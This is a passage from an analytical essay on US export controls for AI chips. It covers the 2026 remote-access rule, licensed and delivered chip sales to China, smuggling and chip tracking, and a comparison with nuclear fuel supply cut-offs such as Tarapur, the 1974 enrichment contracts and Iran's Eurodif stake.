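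Sastry and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took about 19 million chip-hours. Running without interruption, 758 chips would need nearly three years to repeat that training. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability has kept halving every eight months since GPT-4's release, as Egan reports it did in earlier years, the same chips could now match GPT-4 in about a month. The threshold would therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips at one site to train a leading model, but the company could still rent enough to train one at the level of 2023.

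The rule also applies to chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Similarly, American nuclear agreements usually require countries that buy American reactor fuel to get American consent before reprocessing it.

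Chip suppliers must also obtain a data centre's own checks on its clients, including who owns those clients. If the data centre can't or won't provide the checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. This fits Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect well. A cloud company in Jakarta has to show its client list to an American supplier, which has to be able to show it to BIS, even if none of the clients is Chinese.

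Building its own chip doesn't free a developer from the rules either. Since January 2025 foundries have had to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer is based. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers without existing BIS approval in countries such as Israel.

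BIS also said it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export system. Malaysia's dependence on American chips thus gives Washington a way to influence how Malaysia polices its own companies.

Perhaps most unsettling for a buyer, BIS now says that a 2023 control already covered sales to data centres whose main user, meaning the one doing more than half of the computing, was Chinese. It advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. Yet BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, as the law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies that followed the earlier advice may disagree with the new position, and they have an argument. According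 to WilmerHale, BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. A court could therefore narrow the rule, which would change the terms again.

US agencies also appear to have disagreed about the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, inferred that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had resisted to the end, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. This is plausible because agencies seldom disown their own rules in a press release. A buyer trying to predict its supply therefore has to guess which department will prevail, as well as what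 the government wants.

The rule covers exports, and a chip in an American data centre has not left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule doesn't apply to computing rented from a site in the United States. Renting there makes a Chinese customer more dependent on the American government, because the chips stay under its direct jurisdiction.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

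The H200 sales show that a licence does not guarantee a delivery. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the licensing records. From December 2025 through May 2026, companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to Chinese customers, and BIS had approved 879,000 of them, about a quarter, all Nvidia H200s or AMD MI325Xs. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD, all companies that the Pentagon says have links to the Chinese military.

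EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". McGuire's complaint that more than 30 per cent of the chips "went to" such companies overstates the evidence, because the records show approvals, not deliveries. Publishing the records is another example of the panopticon effect, since a committee of a foreign legislature made public how many processors Tencent had been cleared to buy.

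Deliveries came much later than approvals. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, about ten Chinese companies had clearance but none had received any chips, Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few".

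Sales then rose, and Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about 30,000 dollars each, that would be 80,000 chips. Even at half that price, it would be 160,000, less than a fifth of the number approved by May.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no more such sales. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A Chinese company that had spent months getting through the licensing process thus received substantial deliveries for about one quarter.

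Chinese regulators were an obstacle as well as the American government. They held back approval for large imports to reduce the country's reliance on American technology. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that this left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in the quarter to October, each would have brought in only 4,000 dollars, roughly what an H100 earns in a month at the rental price given by Sastry and colleagues. Most of those chips, if they exist, were probably unsold stock or belonged to someone else.

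This episode supports the view that a chip buyer depends on governments, but not the narrower claim that the supplier's government alone decides. Washington issued licences, Beijing blocked imports, and Nvidia halted shipments its licences allowed. Any of the three could stop the trade, and the buyer controlled none of them. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China".

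### Whether the controls leak too much to matter

If buyers can easily get around export controls, their dependence is weaker than the law suggests. There is substantial evidence of leaks. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American technology to China. The goods included servers with Nvidia chips. The charges are unproven, but if they are accurate, this one scheme moved about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter of 2026, although Reuters does not say how long the diversion lasted.

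Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold computing time to large Chinese technology companies. American authorities have investigated for over two years whether it also sent chips to China, and in late November 2026 the government put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist. The listing restricts their supply but is not a court's finding of guilt. Before the November rule, companies in Singapore could buy the chips without a licence, so much of Megaspeed's business may have been legal.

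A third piece of evidence is a study, described by the Indian Express, that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. The study strengthens earlier claims by American officials about the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But weights can at best indicate the type of chip, not its location. The developers could have used smuggled chips, or rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia when most lawyers thought that was allowed.

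The two routes affect dependence differently. The American government had left a gap in its controls for rented computing, then closed much of it with one rule. Chinese developers that used the gap depended on Washington even while they needed no licence. Smuggling is harder to stop because smugglers don't apply for licences. At 30,000 dollars each, 2.5 billion dollars would buy about 83,000 chips, or 2 per cent of the 3.4 million that companies sought for China in six months. That is enough for one large cluster but probably not for an industry. Nobody outside the trade knows the total smuggled, and prosecutors see only the schemes they uncover.

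A buyer of smuggled chips also has no legitimate supplier to ask for replacements or technical support. It will probably lose more time to faults than Meta, which had to work hard to keep 16,384 chips productive even with open access to Nvidia.

Sellers and legislators are now trying to track chips after delivery. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips a site has and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery and limit the types and quantities of chips it sells to particular countries. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one large cluster contains, so it still doesn't cover most Nvidia chips.

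Nvidia can change these limits as it chooses, so its customers now face company restrictions as well as government ones. Congress may make some of the checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced AI processors and reports of diversion. Nvidia has opposed such a requirement, although it supports a law that would confirm BIS's power over remote access. On 26 November Reuters reported that the act might be added to the annual defence bill, which Congress expected to pass in December. If these measures work, there will be fewer leaks and buyers will depend more on the seller's approval than they did in 2025.

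### What the sellers' governments need in return

The American government depends on others too. American AI companies get most of their processors from TSMC, whose most advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. In a December 2025 letter about sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 75 per cent and credited Nvidia's designs and TSMC's production. Washington can refuse chips to China because of this combination, but a blockade or war that closed Taiwan's ports would cut off the supply, and American developers would lose the most.

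This gives Taiwan some influence over the United States, but less than TSMC's market share suggests. Taiwan relies on American weapons and the prospect of American help in a war, so it can hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States. Even its restriction on chip exports to South Africa, which it does not rely on for defense, lasted only days.

China has more leverage. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many other parts of precision machines, and produces almost all of the world's gallium, which some specialized chips require. In August 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States.

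The clearest test of this view came in autumn 2025. In late September the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries they own at least half of, which would have affected many Chinese firms. On 9 October China announced that it would require licences for foreign goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, including goods made and traded entirely outside China. The Chinese rule resembled the American foreign direct product rule, but was based on minerals rather than machinery. Within weeks Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. China suspended its new rare-earth rules, and BIS suspended the subsidiary rule until 9 November 2026, unless the suspension is extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

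The American government gave up a control it had just introduced, which is good evidence that China's hold on minerals limits what Washington can do. It is weaker evidence that this hold limits the controls on AI chips, because the truce left those in place. Mineral controls are also clumsier than chip controls because they hurt manufacturers everywhere, including those that supply China. Other countries can open mines and refineries if prices stay high for long enough, and few expect anyone to replicate TSMC or ASML as quickly.

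Most buyers have nothing comparable to bargain with. Malaysia assembles and tests a sizable share of the world's chips, which may make Washington more willing to listen to it, but the November rule still applied to it immediately. Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand have even less to bargain with in the chip trade. Mutual dependence is a fairly good description of the relationship between the United States and China, but not of a middle-sized buyer's position.

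### Whether dependence could become a bargain

In "Chips for Peace", a 2024 *Lawfare* essay, the AI law specialist Cullen O'Keefe proposed a way to make the arrangement more attractive to such countries. The name and idea come from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology with countries that accepted limits on military use. O'Keefe wanted the United States and its allies, which control the chip supply chain, to form a group whose members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home and sharing its benefits widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would also coordinate to stop outsiders from undermining those commitments, for example through controls on chips and cloud computing.

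Under this plan, buyers would still depend on the suppliers' governments, but in return they would get a share of the benefits and a known set of conditions. A country like Indonesia might reasonably prefer that to trying to build its own foundry. The plan also gives the controls a purpose that a buyer could share, since Indonesia has as much reason as the United States to want dangerous AI under control.

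Its weak point is that members would have to trust the suppliers to keep their word, and the suppliers' record since 2022 gives them little reason to. The worldwide rule of January 2025 included a small version of the bargain, letting countries raise their allowance by making security commitments, but the American government abandoned the rule four months later. The November 2026 rule has no comparable exchange. It sets out penalties for countries that tolerate evasion but does not promise an allowance or a guaranteed period of supply to those that police their companies well.

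A treaty would bind the suppliers more firmly than a regulation, which BIS can change on the day it publishes a new rule. But governments control chips mainly to keep an advantage over a rival, and a treaty that guaranteed supply would limit their freedom to do that. O'Keefe's proposal relies on the suppliers' power over chips, but would also require them to give up some of it.

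## The view that chips are not AI's fissile material

O'Keefe's bargain assumes that governments can control AI through chips, much as they tried to control nuclear weapons through fissile material. Critics reject this assumption. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, specialists in military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no "excludable input", meaning one that its holders can keep from others. Klyman and Piliero grant in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that both technologies depend on physical inputs, but think the differences matter more. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), and collected the usual objections to doing so.

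Most of this debate is about arms control, meaning whether governments could track and restrict chips and check that other governments keep an agreement. Hatz sorted the 43 works into four areas: early attempts to govern a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of these covers the work of producing a critical input. A difference between chips and uranium could therefore ruin a plan for chip inspections without changing how much industrial work a chip buyer avoids.

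### Many uses, and no point at which a buyer has enough

Kahn and Horowitz's first objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and fission's most important use in world politics is the bomb. Companies and governments use AI across the economy, and most of its military uses, such as decision support, are not weapons. AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a larger supply of physics PhDs, which nobody regulates like weapons.

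Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a clear line between civil and military use, since power stations need neither weapons-grade uranium nor reprocessing. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

They overstate how clear the nuclear line is. They say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France reprocesses used fuel from its power stations. Inspectors can, however, measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and compare the result with a limit, whereas no measurement of a chip shows what its owner will do with it. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that enriched uranium has fewer likely uses than a capable AI model.

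AI chips have a wide range of uses, so any limit on them also restricts harmless work, which is a serious problem for arms control. The range of uses also helps explain why an AI developer can buy chips at all. Thousands of companies want them, and their orders pay for the factories, whereas highly enriched uranium has few lawful customers, so no open market for it developed. This strengthens the view that buying chips removes industrial work.

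Kahn and Horowitz also point out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so an AI arms-control agreement has no obvious equivalent of the first bomb to prevent. They allow that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might be an exception.

The same difference makes the buyer's burden last longer. A nuclear state can eventually have enough fissile material. The United States, for example, stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964. An AI developer that stops adding computing power risks falling behind its competitors, so it has to keep buying chips and building data centers to run them.

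### Chips give off no radiation

Customs officers can use radiation detectors to look for nuclear material, and inspectors rely on the radiation from uranium and plutonium to check what a state has declared. Neither method works for chips, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, and a crate of processors looks much like a crate of other electronics.

Defenders of chip controls reply that chips, unlike uranium, can be built to enforce limits on their own use. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that a chip measure how long signals take to reach it from several known places. This would locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. The chip could shut down if it was in the wrong place or its permission to operate had expired.

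These features would need to survive attacks by governments. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that chip-monitoring tools have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that has drafted an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. He supports chip tracking, so his doubts about the current tools carry some weight.

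The objection also matters less for large clusters than for single chips. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100s needs about 140 megawatts, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centres easily. A government could hide a small centrifuge plant of the kind Kemp described more easily than a leading AI cluster, and a few hundred chips more easily than either. Controls on the largest sites can therefore work without radiation to detect, but accounting for every chip probably can't.

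Chips are not radioactive, which lightens the industrial burden on the buyer. A technician can pull a faulty chip out of a server by hand, without the shielding that reprocessing spent nuclear fuel requires.

### Whether the sellers can really exclude anyone

Kahn and Horowitz think controls on nuclear material work because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and depend on raw materials found in only some places. They compare the system to an export cartel, which needs to control something others can't get elsewhere. They don't think chips meet that condition. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate their markets for now, but Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up, and the skill to make slightly less advanced chips is already spreading.

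Belfield (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Like Sastry and colleagues, whose paper he co-wrote, he argues that the chip supply chain has fewer suppliers than the nuclear one. He adds that the chip chain's companies are in the United States, allied countries or Taiwan, and that the chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build.

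Belfield has the stronger argument on production. The main obstacle for weapons programmes was always enrichment rather than raw uranium, which Libya bought as yellowcake. Very few countries could make an advanced AI chip, even with years of work, whereas nearly all could now build a basic centrifuge, if Kemp is right.

Kahn and Horowitz are more convincing on how long the advantage will last. Export controls give the excluded countries a reason to develop substitutes, so controls can delay the spread of a technology but can't prevent it permanently. Sastry and colleagues largely agree, suggesting that limits on chips may affect when others get a capability more than whether they get it. Barnett thinks governments should keep the chip industry concentrated, including by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, because new chips are much easier to track when only a few factories make them.

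If chipmaking spread to more countries, a buyer would still avoid as much factory work as before but would depend less on any one government. The concentration that makes chips controllable therefore matters mainly for the view that buying chips turns the industrial burden into dependence, and less for the view that it removes the burden.

### Copying a trained model

Unlike enriched uranium, a trained AI model can be copied, because it is a file of model weights. Barnett reports that the weights of the best openly released models take up around a terabyte. Copying that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

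Whoever receives a trained model doesn't need the cluster that trained it. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold a terabyte, and two ordinary eight-chip servers would have some memory to spare. At 30,000 dollars a chip, those sixteen chips would cost about half a million dollars.

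Sastry and colleagues found no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which they call a significant limitation of their own comparison. Stolen weapon designs are also easy to copy, but a state that has them still needs fissile material and skilled people, as Pakistan's slow work from Khan's plans showed. Someone with released weights and moderate machine learning skill can skip the most expensive part of the process.

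Developers also can't recall a model once they have released it. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little more on harmful data, and that many models one generation behind the best are free to download. Barnett adds that deleting a dangerous model would not reassure other governments, because nobody can reliably prove that every copy is gone. Training leaves many copies on different chips, along with a series of saved versions.

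This may be the most damaging difference for arms control. A government that stops a rival from buying 100,000 chips has achieved little if the rival can download a model comparable to one it would have trained on them. Kahn and Horowitz expect states to want fewer controlled chips if open models prove good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same danger and say governments should protect weights as well as chips, and prohibit the release of models with, for example, the abilities of an expert virologist. They want security good enough to stop terrorists, because they think keeping out a rival superpower is implausible.

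The ability to copy trained models also changes the industrial burden more than any other difference between AI and nuclear fuel does. In Sastry and colleagues' main comparison, the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium, so a user who downloads one receives the finished product without needing a chip factory or a training cluster. No later export rule can take the model away.

Chips remain a bottleneck for anyone who needs to run more than a few copies of a model. A laboratory can work with sixteen chips, but a company with millions of customers needs many thousands to answer their requests, however it got the weights. A copied model is also only as capable as its developer made it, and training a better one requires a large cluster.

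### How fast the required computing power falls

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computation, through better algorithms, data and training methods. Egan's estimate that the requirement halves every eight months is equivalent to a fall of about 2.8-fold a year. If a task needs N chips today and the requirement falls r-fold each year, then after t years it needs

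N / r^t

chips of the same type, running for the same length of time. For a task that needs 100,000 chips now, the result depends heavily on r. The last column shows when 758 H100s would be enough, which is roughly the point at which the American rule of November 2026 begins to restrict foreign data centres with Chinese customers.

| Fall in requirement per year | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 758 chips are enough |
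|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | 17,000 | 2,800 | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1,700 | 28 | 1.2 years |

Researchers' estimates span this whole range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of around threefold to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for models that matched earlier ones with less training computation. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They had little data and call this method "quite unreliable". The upper end can't be a steady trend, because two years at the 400-fold rate would let a single chip do the work of 100,000.

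The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It compares the training computation of models that reached the same score on a combined test index, then averages the trends for different scores using weights its author chose by judgement. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that developers tune newer models to do well on such tests and that test questions increasingly leak into training data, both of which would make progress look faster than it is. The commenter still agreed that threefold is too low for developers who are catching up, because they can learn from the outputs of existing models.

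A rate between threefold and tenfold seems a reasonable working range for a developer trying to match an existing model. Even the low end is bad for long-term controls, because a limit on cluster size would need to fall every year and would eventually cover equipment that small companies own. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, and thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would also require limits on AI research. Sastry and colleagues would instead use the time controls provide to prepare defences, with help from the more powerful systems that remain under control.

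As a follower needs fewer chips, its industrial burden also falls. If interruptions affected other clusters as they affected Meta's Llama 3 training, a cluster of 2,800 chips would lose less than 2 per cent of its training time to them, compared with up to 61 per cent for a cluster of 100,000. A task that needed a top engineering team one year could be manageable for a small, competent team two years later.

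### Why the leading developers keep buying

The leading developers use the savings from more efficient methods to train better models. If methods become three times as efficient, a company with 100,000 chips can do what would have taken 300,000 a year earlier. But a competitor with 200,000 chips gets much the same improvement and can do what would have taken about 600,000, so having more chips is still an advantage.

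Developers have responded with larger training runs. According to Belfield, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 did in 2019. That is a tenfold increase each year, while the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell threefold a year on one estimate. Belfield thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030, which would take tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and about 5 gigawatts of power.

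Developers also can't rely for long on chips they already own. Belfield points out that new generations arrive so quickly that older ones become uncompetitive within a few years. And as models improve, more people want to use them, which requires more chips.

All of this depends on more computation continuing to produce better models. Kahn and Horowitz doubt that it will, and mention that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fears the approach may stop delivering rapid breakthroughs. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if this relationship failed, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to train large models across scattered sites. The rapid growth of the largest data centres shows that companies with a great deal of money at stake expect the relationship to hold, though they could be wrong.

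### Which nuclear lessons still apply to chip buyers

Hatz collected other objections that are more about the politics of control than about chips. AI changes faster than international institutions can respond, governments disagree about its risks, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has brought them together. These are good reasons to doubt that states would soon agree on nuclear-style inspections, but they have little to do with who organizes a data centre.

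She argues that the comparison can be useful without a close similarity. Nuclear history can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn of policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it is hard to refute because it counts both similarities and differences as successes. Her sample of 43 works also favours the comparison, since she included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI.

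The analogy between chips and nuclear fuel can be looser when used to judge the industrial burden than when used to copy a treaty. Judging the burden only requires that the input be hard to make, that much of the skill be tacit, and that the buyer still have something difficult to operate. Chips meet the first two conditions at least as well as enriched uranium does, and large clusters meet the third.

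One objection does weaken this use of the nuclear record. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, whereas governments ran all the nuclear weapons projects that Hymans studied. If an AI company manages its engineers badly, it may go bankrupt, and a better operator can buy its chips. Iraq's scientists had no better-run project to join, and no one else could lawfully buy Iraq's equipment. The high failure rate of nuclear projects since 1970 therefore probably overstates the risk of failure for private AI developers. It is more relevant to governments that buy chips and try to run them with their own staff.

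## What a supply cut-off does to a buyer of nuclear fuel and to a buyer of chips

A government that runs its own chips with its own staff still has to buy the next ones. The argument that buying chips turns the industrial burden into dependence is weak if a seller's refusal does little harm. Buyers of reactor fuel have the longest record of such refusals, because most countries with reactors have never enriched uranium and several of them have lost a supplier.

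### The American order book closes

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that enriched uranium for others on a large scale. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described in 1975 how the country's three enrichment plants ran out of capacity. At full production, they could supply reactors with a combined output of about 320,000 megawatts. By the end of June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was in charge of the plants, had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and held requests for another 91,000.

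Many of those requests had arrived in a few weeks. In 1973 the AEC had begun to require customers to sign eight years before their first delivery, compared with the two or three years TSMC asks for today. Customers who needed fuel between 1978 and 1982 had until June 1974. European electricity companies showed little interest that spring because they expected to buy from two new European ventures, Urenco and the French-led Eurodif. Then they submitted 33 requests before the deadline. GAO thought they had begun to doubt that the European plants would be ready in time, and the oil crisis had led France and others to plan more reactors.

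The AEC stopped signing contracts in June, except with Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them contracts. If it had then served everyone else in order of application, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of 33. After consulting the State Department, the AEC moved five contracts from Japan to France, Germany and Spain, and another to Puerto Rico so that every American customer had one. Forty-five foreign requests got only contracts conditional on American regulators allowing plutonium as reactor fuel. On 6 August, three days before he left office, Nixon promised that the United States would supply those customers in any case.

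After that the AEC took no more long-term orders. It expected private companies to build the next plants, but none had committed to doing so. The order book stayed closed for five years, according to a 1979 paper from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

No reactor lost its fuel that summer, since the disputed deliveries were at least four years away, but the United States lost customers. Another NRC paper reports that by 1979 Euratom, the European nuclear authority, had ended American enrichment contracts for three German reactors. The United States had also lost four long-term contracts held by Germany and Spain, though the reactors they covered had been cancelled or delayed. A law review article, *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), concluded that American policies had hastened the end of the country's monopoly.

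Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had signed the treaty behind Urenco in 1970, so the closure did not create the European plants. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, suggests that European governments already feared that an American monopoly could leave their reactors without fuel. The events of 1974 gave them evidence for that fear. The rush to build also helped A. Q. Khan obtain his centrifuge designs, because Urenco's Dutch partner gave him access to the data to get a German machine set up quickly.

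### India loses its supplier

India lost its American nuclear fuel despite having a signed agreement, unlike the customers of 1974, who were still waiting for a place in a queue. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and American deliveries began to run late the following year. A 1978 American law then barred nuclear exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection, which India refused to do. In 1980 the US Senate held hearings on two further shipments, about 38 tons in all, of which only one arrived.

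In the record of India's upper house, Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement. The Americans replied that Congress would not accept this. India could have abandoned the agreement, but Rao wanted to keep it until it expired in 1993 because he thought parts of it benefited India.

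In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over the supply on the same terms. France then wanted some form of inspection to continue after 1993, which India rejected, and the talks were still open when Rao spoke that October. France supplied fuel from 1983 until 1993, according to Frontline, an Indian magazine. China reportedly sent 30 tonnes in 1994 and 1995, and Russia sent 50 tonnes in 2001. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the State Department protested that Russia had broken its commitments as a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's objections kept Russia from sending more until 2006, when Russia announced another consignment on safety grounds. Frontline was sceptical of the safety argument because the reactors had just been renovated and were running smoothly.

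India had little exposure to a cut-off. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament in July 1982 that Tarapur was the only Indian nuclear station that needed enriched uranium (Rajya Sabha, 1982). The others ran on natural uranium, which India could supply itself. Indian engineers also learned to replace part of Tarapur's enriched uranium with fuel containing plutonium. Tarapur also needed little fuel. Officials at the company that ran the station expected Russia's first 50 tonnes to last until 2008.

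The Suppliers Group exempted India from its ban in 2008. Russia's fuel company TVEL then signed contracts worth more than 700 million dollars to supply Indian reactors, including Tarapur, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia signs fuel supply contract with India*. Over three decades, the American refusal caused delay, argument and some engineering work for India, but the station stayed in service. The United States had helped India by finding the first replacement supplier itself. A seller that wanted to shut the reactors down would have pressed France to stay out.

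### Iran, the Emirates and the fuel bank

Iran tried to protect itself by taking a stake of about 10 per cent in the Eurodif enrichment plant in the mid-1970s, through a joint company with France. It also lent a billion dollars towards construction. In return it was to receive a tenth of the enriched uranium. After the 1979 revolution the new government halted most of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When it later wanted the uranium, France refused. The two governments settled the financial dispute in 1991 and France repaid the loan with interest, but Iran never received any fuel from the plant. Iranian officials have often cited the episode as a reason to enrich at home. Their argument is weaker than they claim because Iran broke off the arrangement first, but the episode shows that a shareholder has no more control than a customer when the plant is in another country.

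By contrast, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, and banned both in its own law. The agreement lets it ask for new terms if the United States offers a neighbour better ones. In 2012 the Emirati nuclear company spread its orders for uranium and enrichment over six suppliers, including Urenco, France's Areva and Russia's Tenex. The contracts were worth about 3 billion dollars and covered some fifteen years. The country now runs four large reactors without an enrichment plant.

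The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it filled in 2019. A state can buy from the reserve if it has no other source and has met its inspection obligations. The reserve holds 90 tonnes, or roughly three years' fuel for one 1,000-megawatt reactor. The four Emirati reactors, which total about 5,600 megawatts, would use that in about six months. The reserve could supply a small buyer during a dispute, but a country with a large nuclear programme would need other sellers.

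Even the United States, the former monopolist in uranium enrichment, came to depend on imports. The last of the three American plants closed in 2013, and in 2023 American electricity companies bought about a quarter of their enrichment from Russia. Congress banned Russian enriched uranium in May 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027 for companies with no alternative. Russia responded that November with export restrictions. American reactors kept running because the companies had other suppliers, stored fuel and several years to rearrange their contracts.

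### What protected fuel buyers

Access to rival sellers did the most to protect buyers of nuclear fuel from a cut-off. India found three replacement suppliers, and the Emirates made sure that no single government could stop all its deliveries. Contracts gave less protection than they seemed to. Tarapur lost its supply despite a thirty-year agreement, and Iran did not get its fuel despite owning a share in the enrichment plant.

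Stockpiles worked because fuel is compact, keeps well and costs little compared with the reactor it feeds. GAO's figures allow a rough calculation. A reactor of 1,000 megawatts needed about 100,000 units of enrichment work a year, which the AEC sold at 42.10 dollars each:

100,000 × $42.10 ≈ $4.2 million a year

Even including the cost of the uranium, a year's reserve was a small expense for an electricity company that had paid hundreds of millions for its reactor.

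Some countries built their own enrichment plants anyway. Britain, Germany and France had large reactor programmes, so their plants could expect enough orders to pay for themselves. Argentina lacked that demand, but it began a secret enrichment plant in 1978, after the United States had stopped supplying uranium for its research reactors. Its officials blamed the American refusal when they announced the plant in 1983. The refusal may have been a pretext as well as a cause, since Argentina, like Iran, may have wanted the option of a weapon. Still, these cases suggest that sellers lose their leverage if they use it too freely. GAO warned in 1975 that the United States might lose its influence over other countries' nuclear policies as they found new sources of enrichment.

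### Stopping and falling behind

Operators refuel a reactor every year or two, usually replacing about a third of the fuel each time. If the new fuel doesn't come, the reactor can finish its cycle and perhaps run for a few more weeks at reduced power before it stops. A buyer with a year's fuel in store has another year to find a seller.

Chips don't run out in this way. If Nvidia refuses the next order, the chips in the data centre will train the same models and answer the same requests the following week. The owner loses ground only as others add more. If rivals' computing power doubles every T months and the buyer's stays frozen, a buyer that starts with a share s of its rivals' computing power has, after t months,

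s × 2^(−t/T)

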